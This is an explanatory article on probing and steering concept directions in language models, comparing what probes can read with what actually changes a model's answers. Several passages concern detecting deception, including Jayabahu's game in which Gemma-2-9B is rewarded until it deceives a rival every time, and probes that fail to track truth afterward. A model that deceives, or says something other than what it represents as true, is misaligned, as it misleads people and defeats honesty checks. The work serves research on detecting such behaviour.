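# Causal tests and decision-boundary measures of concept representations in language models

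## Reading a concept in a language model versus showing that the model uses it

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and predicts how it continues. To do this, it computes many long lists of numbers. Researchers can often use a probe to recover from these numbers whether a statement in the text is true, or which side of a contested question the model would take. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that is trained to predict a label from the numbers without changing the model.

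A probe that predicts well shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to answer. To test whether it does, researchers change the model's internal representation and measure the effect on the output. The two kinds of test often disagree, which matters to anyone who hopes to check a model's honesty by examining its internals. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes a model whose answers no longer reflect its internal representation as one that "knows something but says something else".

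### From a prompt to an answer

A language model first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a series of processing steps called layers. The list at each token position after a given layer is called a hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, while Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers, according to *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026). A 100-token prompt produces about 13 million hidden-state numbers in the Llama model before the first word of the answer appears.

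Each layer adds to the hidden state instead of overwriting it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the mechanisms inside neural networks, write the update in two steps. If h_{ℓ−1} stands for the hidden states that enter layer ℓ, then

h′_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1})

h_ℓ = h′_ℓ + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Attn is attention, the part of the layer that moves information from one token position to another. MLP is a small network that transforms each position separately. The formulas omit a rescaling step. Because every step is an addition, a hidden state late in the network equals the original token's numbers plus everything the layers have added since. Information that an early layer added can therefore remain long after the computation that uses it has finished, or even if no later computation uses it.

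Attention lets a position take in information from earlier positions but not from later ones, and the model produces its answer from the last position after the final layer. As Laubrock points out, this means that when a prompt presents a statement and then asks a question about it, information about the statement can reach the answer only through the positions that follow the statement.

At the last position, the model multiplies the hidden state h by a large table of learned numbers, the unembedding matrix, to give every token in the vocabulary a score. The softmax function turns these scores into next-token probabilities. If u_t is the matrix row for token t, the probability of t is proportional to exp(u_t · h). For a true-or-false question, the relevant probabilities are those of "True" and "False". Researchers can apply the same step to earlier layers to see how the answer develops.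 *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) does this for four-option multiple-choice questions, where the probability of each option starts at the chance level of 0.25.

A hidden state of 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and a concept direction is a direction in that space associated with a concept, such as truth or a political leaning. The idea behind concept directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. In the survey by Barez and colleagues, a direction φ represents a concept if the product φ · h approximately measures how strongly the concept is present in the hidden state h, and if adding or subtracting a multiple of φ changes the model's behavior accordingly. A direction can meet the first condition, about measurement, without meeting the second, about influence. The survey finds support for a weak version of the hypothesis,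 in which some concepts have such a direction, but lists many counterexamples to the strong version, in which all concepts do. These include concepts that spread over several interacting parts of the space.

### Where the labels come from

Researchers who use probes pick a concept in advance. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls this the concept-based approach, in which researchers propose concepts that a network might use, then look for components that appear to correspond to them. They also need labeled examples, which are much easier to get for facts than for opinions.

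For facts, the label is whether a statement is true. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) used three public datasets: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from search queries), SciQ (science exam questions) and CREAK (true and false assertions). Laubrock used geographic statements with and without "not", and statements about diverse facts. These labels don't depend on the model, so researchers can score both the probe and the model's own answers against them.

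Opinions have no answer key, so researchers have used several substitutes, including the model's own forced choice. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, gave six models 220 contested questions, from student debt to which of two software standards a small team should build on, and told each model to pick one of two sides. They asked each question six times and varied the order of the sides. The picks split evenly in 13 of the 1,320 model-question pairs, which the researchers dropped. A forced choice can reflect either a firm position or a faint lean. On the public policy questions, Muse Glimmer 30B took a strong position 73% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 only 4% of the time, although both received a label on nearly every question. Pradhan and colleagues therefore define a model's position as its behavior under this procedure and make no claim about belief.

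Surveys offer another kind of label, which is how a group of people answered. A common source is OpinionQA, which *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (2025) describes as 500 contentious questions from 14 waves of a Pew Research Center panel, with nine demographic traits for each respondent. The compilers chose questions with large differences between groups, so the set is a poor guide to how much groups differ on an average question. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) used Pew data of this type and formed 169 groups from pairs of traits, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29. Each group's label is its distribution of answers, rather than the single side that a forced choice gives.

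The concept can also be the political leaning of a text or its author. Robbani describes work by Kim and colleagues, who located a representation of political ideology inside a model and checked it against scores derived from legislators' votes.

These opinion labels record what the model picked, how a group answered, or how a politician voted, not which answer to the contested question is right. A probe's high accuracy at predicting the model's forced choices is therefore not evidence of whether those choices are right. The labels are also not interchangeable, because a direction that tracks how Democrats tend to answer may not track what the model would choose.

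### Reading and using

All of the research that follows concerns whether one can read a concept from the hidden state and whether changing the concept there changes the output.

A train ticket illustrates the difference. Suppose the ticket has the passenger's name printed next to a barcode that encodes only the route and date. An inspector can read the name correctly on every ticket, but the platform gate scans only the barcode, so changing the printed name doesn't affect whether the gate opens.

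In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) studied how language models represent their own uncertainty, measured as the entropy of the next-token probabilities. Entropy is low when nearly all the probability is on one token and high when it is spread over many. They grouped hidden states at layer 21 by entropy and averaged within each group. The averages formed an orderly curve, so entropy was easy to read from the hidden states. However, pushing hidden states toward different points on that curve barely changed the entropy of the output. Changing a related representation, which tracked how surprising the latest input token was, did change the output's entropy. The researchers could not have told which representation affected the output from how neatly the two sets of averages lined up.

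A truth probe can also rely partly on information that has little effect on the model's answers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests such a probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct by breaking the model's hidden states into many small components. Removing components that both the probe and the model relied on flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing an equal number that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

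A concept can be readable but unused for several reasons. Barez and colleagues mention that a probe may pick up something that merely correlates with the concept, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. Or the concept may be present, but no later layer uses it. A flexible enough probe can even find patterns in noise. Researchers can also wrongly conclude that a concept is unused. If they delete it from the hidden state and the output stays the same, the model may still have used it, because a second copy elsewhere can replace the deleted one.

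Whether a model uses a direction also depends on the task, so a claim that it does needs to specify the output. Pradhan and colleagues trained probes to tell requests that matched a model's forced choice from requests that went against it. On public policy, the probe was 0.88 accurate at recovering the side that Ministral 14B had picked, against a baseline of 0.53, even though that model's replies followed the user's stated leaning almost perfectly. The researchers then pushed the hidden states against the model's own side. When the user had asked for help in thinking a question through, this reversed the replies of two of the three models they could test this way. When the user had asked for the best case for an assigned side, the same push did not change the argument.

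Robbani distinguishes a third property, whether the model's internal arrangement of groups matches how the groups really differ. In Mistral-7B, it matched fairly well for several pairs of traits, but replacing the entire demographic identity in the prompt moved the model's predicted survey answers by less than 2% of their error.

### How the dispute arose

The first studies that could be called probing date from 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from fixed word vectors. A year later, Shi, Padhi and Knight did the same with the hidden states of a translation system, and Alain and Bengio proposed the idea for image models. By 2019, researchers had decoded many properties from neural networks. Early on, they tended to treat being able to decode a property as a sign that the network used it. In 2018, for example,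 Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema preferred linear probes because a more complex probe might infer features that the network does not use, which suggests that a linear probe would avoid this problem.

Belinkov (2021) collected the objections to probing in *Probing Classifiers*. His central objection is that the probe is trained separately from the model, and that its accuracy describes the hidden states but not what the model does with them. He cites an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who trained a model on data in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property did not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the hidden states.

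Belinkov also reports two direct tests of use, which reached opposite conclusions. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) adjusted a language model's hidden states using a probe for whether a subject is singular or plural. The model then did better on tests of subject-verb agreement, and they concluded that probes can find features that the model uses. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties such as parts of speech from the hidden states and found that removing a highly decodable property could do little damage to the model's predictions. The two findings are compatible because they concern different properties and different interventions, and they suggest that use has to be tested separately for each concept.

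With larger models, the debate moved from grammar to truth. Burns and colleagues reported in 2022 that probes were slightly more reliable about facts than the models' own answers, and some researchers described this gap as lying. Liu and colleagues examined that interpretation in 2023 with two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They compared the probabilities a model assigns to its answers when queried with the output of a probe on its final hidden state. In their illustration, the model is asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer. It assigns a probability of 0.70 to "yes" and 0.20 to "no", while the probe assigns a probability of 0.9 to "yes" being incorrect.

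| Accuracy (%) | GPT2-XL, query | GPT2-XL, probe | GPT-J, query | GPT-J, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| SciQ | 76.1 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CREAK | 51.1 | 63.5 | 50.4 | 71.0 |

Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements between probe and query by how confident each was. In confabulation, the query is wrong and the probe is unsure. In "deception", a term they put in quotation marks and used without any claim about intent, the query is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. In heterogeneity, probe and query each do better on a different part of the data. Most disagreements were confabulation or heterogeneity. Only CREAK had a notable number of "deception" cases, and the probe also made many errors there. Averaging probe and query worked better than the probe alone in four of six comparisons, which fits the view that each contains some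 information the other lacks.

The comparison somewhat favored the probe, which had learned from many labeled examples while the model had seen none. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL on such examples, it outperformed the probe on SciQ and CREAK, but not on BoolQ. Querying the model without this training did no better than chance on CREAK, and Liu and colleagues suspected that a better prompt would have improved this result. More importantly, the taxonomy only compares the probe's predictions with the model's. The researchers did not alter any hidden states, so the taxonomy cannot show whether the model used what the probe found.

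Later work has looked for the point at which a model stops using a concept that can still be read from it. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) studies five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and finds that a model's judgment of an input can stay readable even when its stated verdict changes. The disruption to the verdict occurs late in the network, after the judgment has become readable.

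### Two boundaries

A linear probe gives each hidden state h a score, w · h + b, where the researcher fits w and b to labeled examples. Its decision boundary is the surface where the score is zero and the predicted label flips. This boundary belongs to the probe, so fitting the probe to a different set of examples would change the boundary without changing the model's answers.

The model has its own switching point, where "True" and "False" become equally probable. At the final layer, this point follows from the formula for next-token probabilities. If we ignore the last rescaling step, it is the surface of hidden states h where (u_True − u_False) · h = 0. At earlier layers, the answer also depends on the computation in the remaining layers, so the surface may be curved. Research that borrows from the psychology of perception, such as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), treats the switching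 point as a threshold on the amount of evidence.

The two surfaces need not coincide, and negated statements show how far apart they can be. Laubrock presented models with sentences such as "The city of Lyon is not in Spain". In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants, a probe at the last position of the prompt separated true from false sentences perfectly. Yet both models answered "False" almost every time, and Apertus's graded probabilities even tended to rank the sentences in the wrong order. After a round of training on example dialogues, Apertus's answers separated the sentences perfectly, and OLMo 2's came much closer to doing so. The probe's accuracy was perfect both before and after this training, so it did not reveal the change in the answers.

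## How a decision boundary is fitted, and what it means for it to move

How researchers fit a probe's boundary affects every number they later compute from it. To fit a linear probe for truth, they run the model on labeled statements and save one hidden state h for each, usually from the last token at one chosen layer. They then search for a list of weights w, one for each number in h, and a single offset b that give true statements positive scores and false statements negative ones. The score w · h + b multiplies each number in h by its weight, sums the results and adds the offset. Finally, the researchers score statements that they left out of the fitting.

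The last step matters because hidden states are large. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted probes on 1,116 statements about where cities are and tested them on 478 others. Their main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so the probe had far more weights than examples. A linear probe in that position can nearly always fit its examples perfectly, even if the labels are random, so only its performance on new statements is informative.

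### Margin, accuracy and AUROC

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and fitting gives w = (3, 4) and b = −10. The margin is the score divided by the length of w, which is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The table lists made-up hidden states for six statements, with their margins for b = −10 and two other offsets.

| Statement | Label | h | w · h | Margin, b = −10 | Margin, b = −2.5 | Margin, b = −35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
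| Surat is in India | true | (6, 3) | 30 | 4 | 5.5 | −1 |
| Riga is in Latvia | true | (4, 2) | 20 | 2 | 3.5 | −3 |
| Mâcon is in France | true | (1, 0.5) | 5 | −1 | 0.5 | −6 |
| Palembang is in the Dominican Republic | false | (1, 3) | 15 | 1 | 2.5 | −4 |
| Dharān is in Ecuador | false | (0, 0) | 0 | −2 | −0.5 | −7 |
| Bissau is in Congo | false | (−2, −1) | −10 | −4 | −2.5 | −9 |

With b = −10, the probe gets Mâcon and Palembang wrong, so its accuracy is 4 out of 6, or 67%. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the statements, not on the boundary. There are nine ways to pair a true statement with a false one, and the true statement scores higher in every pair except Mâcon and Palembang, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89.

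Changing the offset to −2.5 moves Mâcon to the correct side and raises accuracy to 83%. Changing it to −35 makes the probe classify everything as false, and accuracy falls to 50%. The AUROC stays at 0.89 in both cases, because a new offset adds the same amount to every score and doesn't change their order. A high AUROC with poor accuracy therefore points to a badly placed boundary rather than missing information. An AUROC near 0 is also informative, since it means the probe ranks almost every pair in the wrong order. Changing the direction of w can alter both accuracy and AUROC.

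Multiplying w and b by ten multiplies every score by ten but does not change the boundary or the margins. Margins are therefore easier to compare than raw scores, but they do not measure confidence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, point out that a middling value can mean that the model is unsure about a statement or that the probe separates statements poorly. Mapping the score to the range from 0 to 1 does not distinguish between these two cases.

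### Different ways to place the boundary

A logistic probe converts the score z into an estimated probability that the statement is true, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Fitting adjusts the weights in small steps to raise the probability of the correct labels, and it penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. Poulis and colleagues used 1,000 steps. They first subtracted the average hidden state from every example and then fitted the probe without an offset, which forces the boundary to pass through the average.

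The mean-difference probe needs no search. If μ_T and μ_F are the average hidden states of true and false statements, the direction is w = μ_T − μ_F. A boundary halfway between the averages has the offset b = −w · (μ_T + μ_F)/2. One variant, the Fisher discriminant, also corrects for how the hidden states spread out.

A support vector machine (SVM) fits the boundary with the widest gap between the two classes, usually with some allowance for examples on the wrong side. Only the examples nearest the boundary or on the wrong side of it determine its position, whereas in a mean-difference probe every example contributes to its class average and so affects the boundary.

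Most truth probes put true and false at opposite ends of a single axis, use facts about the world as a stand-in for what the model has learned, and read only the last token. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad disagreed with these three assumptions, so they built on the SVM to create sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning). It treats a statement as a bag of hidden states, one per token, with a single label for the whole bag.

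sAwMIL fits its boundary in three stages. An SVM first learns from whole bags and finds the tokens that best distinguish one class. The procedure then labels a token as positive only if it scores near the top and comes from the part of the sentence that completes the claim. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", nothing before "Latvia" can be true or false yet. Finally, an ordinary SVM learns from the relabeled tokens. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad repeat this for three questions, namely whether a statement is true, false, or neither, and combine the scores into three probabilities.

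They also use conformal prediction, which sets thresholds using a separate group of labeled statements, the calibration data. It returns a set of labels rather than just one, and the set contains the right label with at least a chosen probability. A set with two labels indicates uncertainty, and an empty set indicates a statement unlike those in the calibration data.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used invented names to write statements that are neither true nor false relative to what a model has learned, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Across 16 models and three subject areas, mean-difference probes and similar two-class methods often confidently labeled such statements true or false, even with conformal prediction added. sAwMIL did better, including on subject areas that were not used to fit it. Its directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, which may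 be partly because each of the two probes also has to keep the invented statements on its negative side, and this can tilt both directions. Steering along the "true" direction also affected the models' outputs.

### Checking what the probe has picked up

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels, refit the probe and test it again. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) does this for a probe that sorts texts by emotion. The probe reaches 63.6% accuracy with the real labels and 10.6% with shuffled labels, close to the 10.0% expected from guessing. This shows that the probe has found something that correlates with the labels and has not merely memorized them.

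However, the probe may have detected which words the texts contain. A classifier given only word frequencies from the same texts reached 54.6%, so its gain over guessing was more than four fifths of the probe's. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) reports a similar result for the concept of ambition in Llama-3-8B. Averaging the token lists before the first layer, when the model has not yet combined any words, already gives 87% accuracy. Shuffling the labels would not reveal this problem, because it also breaks the link between words and labels.

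How much hidden states add over the text varies by concept. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-based classifier detects jailbreak attempts with an AUROC of 0.981, compared with 0.932 and 0.669 for probes on two models. For sentiment, the probes do better, at 0.966 and 0.972 against 0.834, because counting words handles phrases such as "not bad" poorly. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the probes, which came from another model and used no labels for the new one. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) finds that hidden states add only 2.4 percentage points to the best text-based prediction of whether an answer will be correct, which is within the noise. They add 7.4 points over word frequencies in predicting whether the model will refuse to answer or make something up.

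Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turned such comparisons into a scale. The floor is how well one can predict the label from simple inputs, and the ceiling is how well one can predict it from everything the model received. A probe's normalized score is

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg tried this on small networks that he had trained to combine the results of several studies, a task for which he could calculate both limits exactly. When he changed the kind of data, the probe's score for one quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less information about that quantity, not because the representation was worse. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the normalized score rose from 0.78 to 0.82. For real language models the ceiling can only be estimated, so the correction is less certain.

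A probe should also work on topics and sentence forms absent from its fitting data. Poulis and colleagues fitted probes on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 on, the probes were nearly perfect on plain statements, but their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10. A direction that tracks whether the city and country belong together would produce this pattern, because a matching pair makes a plain statement true and a negated one false. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both forms.

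If two labels always coincide in the data, it can be unclear which one a probe tracks, even if the probe passes tests on new examples. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret digit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the digit and tell a rival the other digit. In conversations with allies, the true digit and the required answer are identical, so a probe fitted on those conversations could be tracking either one.

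Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing this way until it deceived the rival every time. At the final layer, a truth probe that he had fitted on ally conversations scored an AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations. The hidden states still contained information about the truth, since a probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on them. However, this second probe had about twice as many examples, and it may have relied on a copy of the digit left over from the prompt.

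### Moving the boundary by changing the labels

A boundary can turn, which researchers measure with the cosine between the old and new w (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle), or slide, which changes b. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, used such movement to assess how firmly a model separates true statements from others. Their framework, P-StaT, is inspired by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's theory of belief, in which a rational belief should survive small changes in evidence.

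The study tested 21 open models, with about 3 to 72 billion parameters, on statements about city locations, medical uses of drugs, and word definitions. Some statements were true, some were false, and two other kinds were neither. Fictional statements name things from stories that a model has probably encountered, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Synthetic statements contain generated names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". The models gave the key words in synthetic statements much lower probabilities, which supports the idea that these statements are less familiar to them.

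In the probing arm of the study, Dies and colleagues fitted a sAwMIL probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then relabeled one other group as true and refitted the probe on the same hidden states. This group was either all fictional statements, only those that are true within their story, or synthetic statements with names patterned on the real or the fictional ones. As a control, they also relabeled noise made up of random lists of numbers with the same averages and spread as real hidden states.

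They counted what happened to the factually true test statements. Let B₀ be the ones that the original probe labels true, N₀ the ones that it misses, and B₁ the ones that the new probe labels true. Then

retraction rate = (number in B₀ but not in B₁) / (number in B₀)

expansion rate = (number in B₁ but not in B₀) / (number in N₀).

A retraction is a true statement that the probe used to get right and now gets wrong, and an expansion is the reverse. For city locations, relabeling the synthetic statements with realistic names caused 97 retractions out of 12,391 (0.8%) and 461 expansions out of 734 (63%).

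The table shows retraction rates over all 21 models, calculated from Dies and colleagues' counts. It also includes the mean-difference probe, which they ran for comparison.

| Relabeled as true | sAwMIL: cities | sAwMIL: drugs | sAwMIL: words | Mean difference: cities | Mean difference: drugs | Mean difference: words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, realistic names | 0.8% | 3.0% | 5.1% | 8.8% | 5.7% | 13.3% |
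| Synthetic, fiction-like names | 0.9% | 3.1% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 8.2% | 20.4% |
| Fictional | 2.2% | 1.9% | 5.1% | 6.0% | 4.7% | 11.9% |
| Fictional, true in the story | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Noise | 1.9% | 3.1% | 4.8% | 40.0% | 53.5% | 78.9% |

Dies and colleagues emphasize that synthetic statements often move the sAwMIL boundary as much as fictional ones or more. The retraction rates support this only weakly, since noise causes about as much retraction as synthetic statements in two subject areas and more in the third. Expansion rates separate the conditions better. For city locations, the expansion rate was only 14% with noise, compared with 63% with realistic synthetic statements.

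The mean-difference columns are for the same models and hidden states, yet some of the rates are more than ten times as high. The fitting method explains much of this difference. If relabeled items make up a quarter of the new "true" class, the class average moves a quarter of the way toward them, however far away they are. Dies and colleagues therefore attribute the larger movement to the mean-difference probe rather than to the models. That seems right, but the sAwMIL numbers also depend on a fitting method, so they do not directly measure a model's stability.

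An earlier version of the study, which covered 16 of the 21 models, gives another reason for caution. In that version, relabeling synthetic word definitions made the sAwMIL probe retract 3,233 of 6,915 statements (47%). The comparable figure in the later version is 522 of 10,301 (5%). The five added models cannot explain the drop, because there were fewer retractions across all 21 models than across the earlier 16, so the data or the fitting must have changed. The original probe also correctly identified more of the true statements in the later version (82%, up from 70%), which suggests that the earlier boundary was a poorer fit even before the relabeling.

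The probing arm can describe how the hidden states are arranged. In the 16-model version, Dies and colleagues measured how far apart the kinds of statement lay, using a distance that reflects how much one group's numbers would have to shift to match another's. For city locations, false statements were 0.40 from true ones, synthetic statements 0.58, and fictional statements 2.28. If a group lies close to both true and false statements, the probe's boundary may have to turn sharply to count that group as true, whereas a distant group is easier to accommodate.

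This movement cannot show an effect on the model. The researchers save the hidden states once and change only the labels they give the probe, so the model's answers stay the same however far the boundary turns.

The prompting arm does change the model's input. Dies and colleagues first asked the models to judge the test statements without any added material, then asked again with a prompt containing 100 statements that counted as true under the new definition. Here synthetic statements often caused the most retractions, although the rates varied considerably between models. The ordering of conditions was much the same with 20 or 50 statements. It was also much the same when the original prompt included a list of actually true statements, which makes it less likely that the mere presence of a list explains the differences between conditions.

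A retraction in the prompting arm is a different answer from the model, while in the probing arm it is a different label from a new classifier. Both arms use the same formula, but a higher rate in the prompting arm would not mean that the model's internal representation is more stable than its answers. The prompting arm also does not show which internal representation produced the change, since 100 additional statements affect many parts of the hidden states at once.

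### When the hidden states change too

Many studies compare boundaries across prompts or layers. The hidden states do differ, but if researchers fit a new probe each time, part of the boundary's movement may come from the refitting. To separate the two effects in Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu wrote 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals, fitted a probe on ally conversations under one version, and kept it fixed for the other 14. Its AUROC for the truth in rival conversations ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. When he refitted the probe for each version, the range was 0.080 to 1.000. Under one instruction, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, even though both were perfect on ally conversations. Someone who saw only the refitted scores would probably have concluded that the instruction reversed the model's representation of truth.

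Poulis and colleagues also compared refitted probes, and tested whether a probe from one setting worked in another. They found that the direction depends on the layer. For simple facts about cities, probes from early layers pointed in different directions, while those from late layers were more alike. The truth of arithmetic statements such as "37 + 15 = 52" became readable only in later layers.

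A probe's performance also depends on the task it was fitted on. On statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, a probe fitted on the same task reached an AUROC of about 0.82, while one fitted on lists of two cities reached only 0.57. Performance dropped as soon as the list grew to three cities, perhaps because a model can judge a pair without counting. But longer lists also make longer sentences, and a linear probe at the last token may miss information that the model stores elsewhere.

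Instructions also rotated the boundary. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the new direction was almost at a right angle to the one without an instruction. When the researchers left out "Answer:", the directions stayed closely aligned, so the question alone was not enough to cause this change. A meaningless opening, "Green table running bright", also rotated the direction, though less, so some of the rotation does not come from asking the model to judge truth.

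Two directions can be at right angles and still separate the same statements. Suppose that two numbers in the hidden state each equal 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, and each classifies every statement correctly. Applying the old probe to the new hidden states is therefore more informative than measuring the angle. When Poulis and colleagues did this, the probe's performance on simple facts fell sharply at some layers but not at others, and its performance on the counting tasks fell consistently. The instruction had changed the hidden states enough to impair the old probe, but less uniformly than the angles alone would suggest.

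Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, avoided refitting altogether. For each statement, they instructed the model either to support it or to refute it, and they did this both with and without a passage of background text. Depending on the statement, one of the two responses is true and the other false. They subtracted the hidden state for the false response from the one for the true response, which gives a difference v. If v_c is the difference with context and v_n the one without, the angle between them is

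θ = arccos( v_c · v_n / (‖v_c‖ ‖v_n‖) ).

In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, θ was close to 90 degrees in the early layers and fell sharply toward the middle ones. It then leveled off or rose again, depending on the model and dataset, but never reached zero. Passages that contradicted what a model had learned in training turned the difference more than passages that agreed with it. Context also tended to lengthen the difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, the lengthening was statistically significant at the final layer for seven of the eight datasets.

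Some of this rotation also occurs with irrelevant text. In the two larger models, relevant passages usually rotated the difference more than random text of the same length, though legal material was often an exception. In the two smaller models, random text often rotated it as much or more. Another problem is that the two responses to a statement begin with "Yes" and "No", so v contains the difference between these answers as well as the difference between true and false. Adarsh and colleagues calculated an angle for each statement before averaging, so the yes/no difference does not cancel out. The closer agreement in the middle layers may therefore partly reflect the instruction to answer yes or no.

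### From a boundary to a claim about the model

If a probe works on new topics and beats a classifier that sees only the text, its accuracy supports the claim that the concept is linearly readable at that layer and token position. If a fixed probe starts to fail under a new prompt, the hidden states have changed along the probe's direction, though the concept may still be readable along another. If only a refitted boundary has moved, the cause may be the hidden states, the labels or the fitting method. None of these results shows that the model's answer depends on the probe's direction.

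Adarsh and colleagues looked at that last question separately and found only weak correlations between θ, the angle by which context turned the truth direction, and the change in the probabilities that the models gave to "True" and "False". The distance between the two hidden states correlated more strongly in some cases, but not consistently. Yet steering the models along the mean difference between true and false responses switched nearly all of the outputs in three of the four models, at the best layer and strength they tried.

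## Testing influence by adding, removing or swapping a direction

Researchers commonly test whether a model's answer depends on a direction in one of three ways. They add a multiple of the direction to the hidden state (steering), remove the direction, or swap in its value from another input. They make each change while the model runs, and the remaining layers then compute an answer from the new hidden state.

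In the six-statement example, the made-up hidden state h is (6, 3) for "Surat is in India" and (−2, −1) for "Bissau is in Congo". Dividing the probe's weights (3, 4) by their length gives u = (0.6, 0.8), a direction of length 1. The dot product h · u measures how far a hidden state lies along u. It is 6 for the Surat statement and −2 for the Bissau statement.

| Test | Formula | Surat's new hidden state | New value along u |
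|---|---|---|---|
| Adding, with α = −5 | h′ = h + αu | (3, −1) | 1 |
| Removing | h′ = h − (h · u)u | (2.4, −1.8) | 0 |
| Swapping, with Bissau as the source | h′ = h + [(h_source − h) · u]u | (1.2, −3.4) | −2 |

Adding the direction u shifts h by the same amount along u for every input. Removing it sets the component of h along u to the same value for every input, and swapping replaces one input's component with another's. All three leave the part of h at right angles to u unchanged.

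### Adding a direction

The steering vector v in h′ = h + αv is often the mean difference, partly because steering with a probe's weights can have a weaker effect. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) followed a typical procedure in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They appended either the answer that matched a behavior or the one that did not to multiple-choice questions about that behavior, and saved the hidden state at the answer token. The steering vector was the average difference between the two cases over 250 questions. They then added it at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat while the model answered new questions.

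The best layer for steering varies between models. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters toward and away from seven behaviors, such as refusing requests and agreeing with the user. Raj tried every layer at one strength in each direction, then tried more strengths at nine layers around the best one. The chosen layers were 35–52% of the way through the Llama and Mistral models, but 63–70% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B. Finding no effect at one layer is therefore weak evidence about the others.

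Researchers also choose which token positions to steer. Some steer every token, while Raj began steering at the start of the model's answer. Steering only from that point can miss the direction's influence on how the model processed the prompt.

The dose is harder to compare across studies, because the typical size of a hidden state differs between layers and models. Raj therefore divided the length of the added vector by the average length r of an unsteered hidden state at that layer:

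η = ‖αv‖ / r

At η = 0.2, the added vector is one fifth as long as a typical hidden state.

The most sensitive outcome measure is usually the answer margin, which is the model's score for one answer minus its score for the other. This is different from a probe's margin. When the model must choose between the two answers, steering that raises the answer margin from −3 to −1 raises the probability of the first answer from 5% to 27%. Counting flipped answers would miss this change. For free text, researchers usually need a person or another model to judge the responses, which adds the judge's errors to the measurement.

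### A fixed budget for side effects

A large enough dose of almost any vector changes a model's answers, because it disrupts the model in general. To compare directions fairly, researchers can hold the disruption constant. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between next-token probabilities before steering, p, and after it, q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) log[p(t)/q(t)]

The sum runs over all tokens t. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5 and steering changes this to 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence is about 0.09. It is zero if the probabilities don't change.

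Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measured KL divergence over 16 tokens on neutral prompts that had nothing to do with the behavior they were steering. They adjusted the dose of each direction until the divergence was between 0.09 and 0.11, and only then looked at the effect on the behavior. For small doses, they give the approximations

κ ≈ ½α² vᵀFv

effect ≈ √(2κ) · (v · g) / √(vᵀFv)

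Here κ is the KL divergence, g is the direction in which the behavior changes fastest, and F is a matrix that describes how strongly each direction disturbs the model's predictions. Doubling the strength of the intervention doubles its effect on the behavior but quadruples the KL divergence. Two vectors of equal length can differ greatly in vᵀFv, so giving them the same length does not ensure that they disturb the predictions equally. When κ is fixed, the remaining differences in effect come from how well each vector aligns with g relative to how much it disturbs the predictions.

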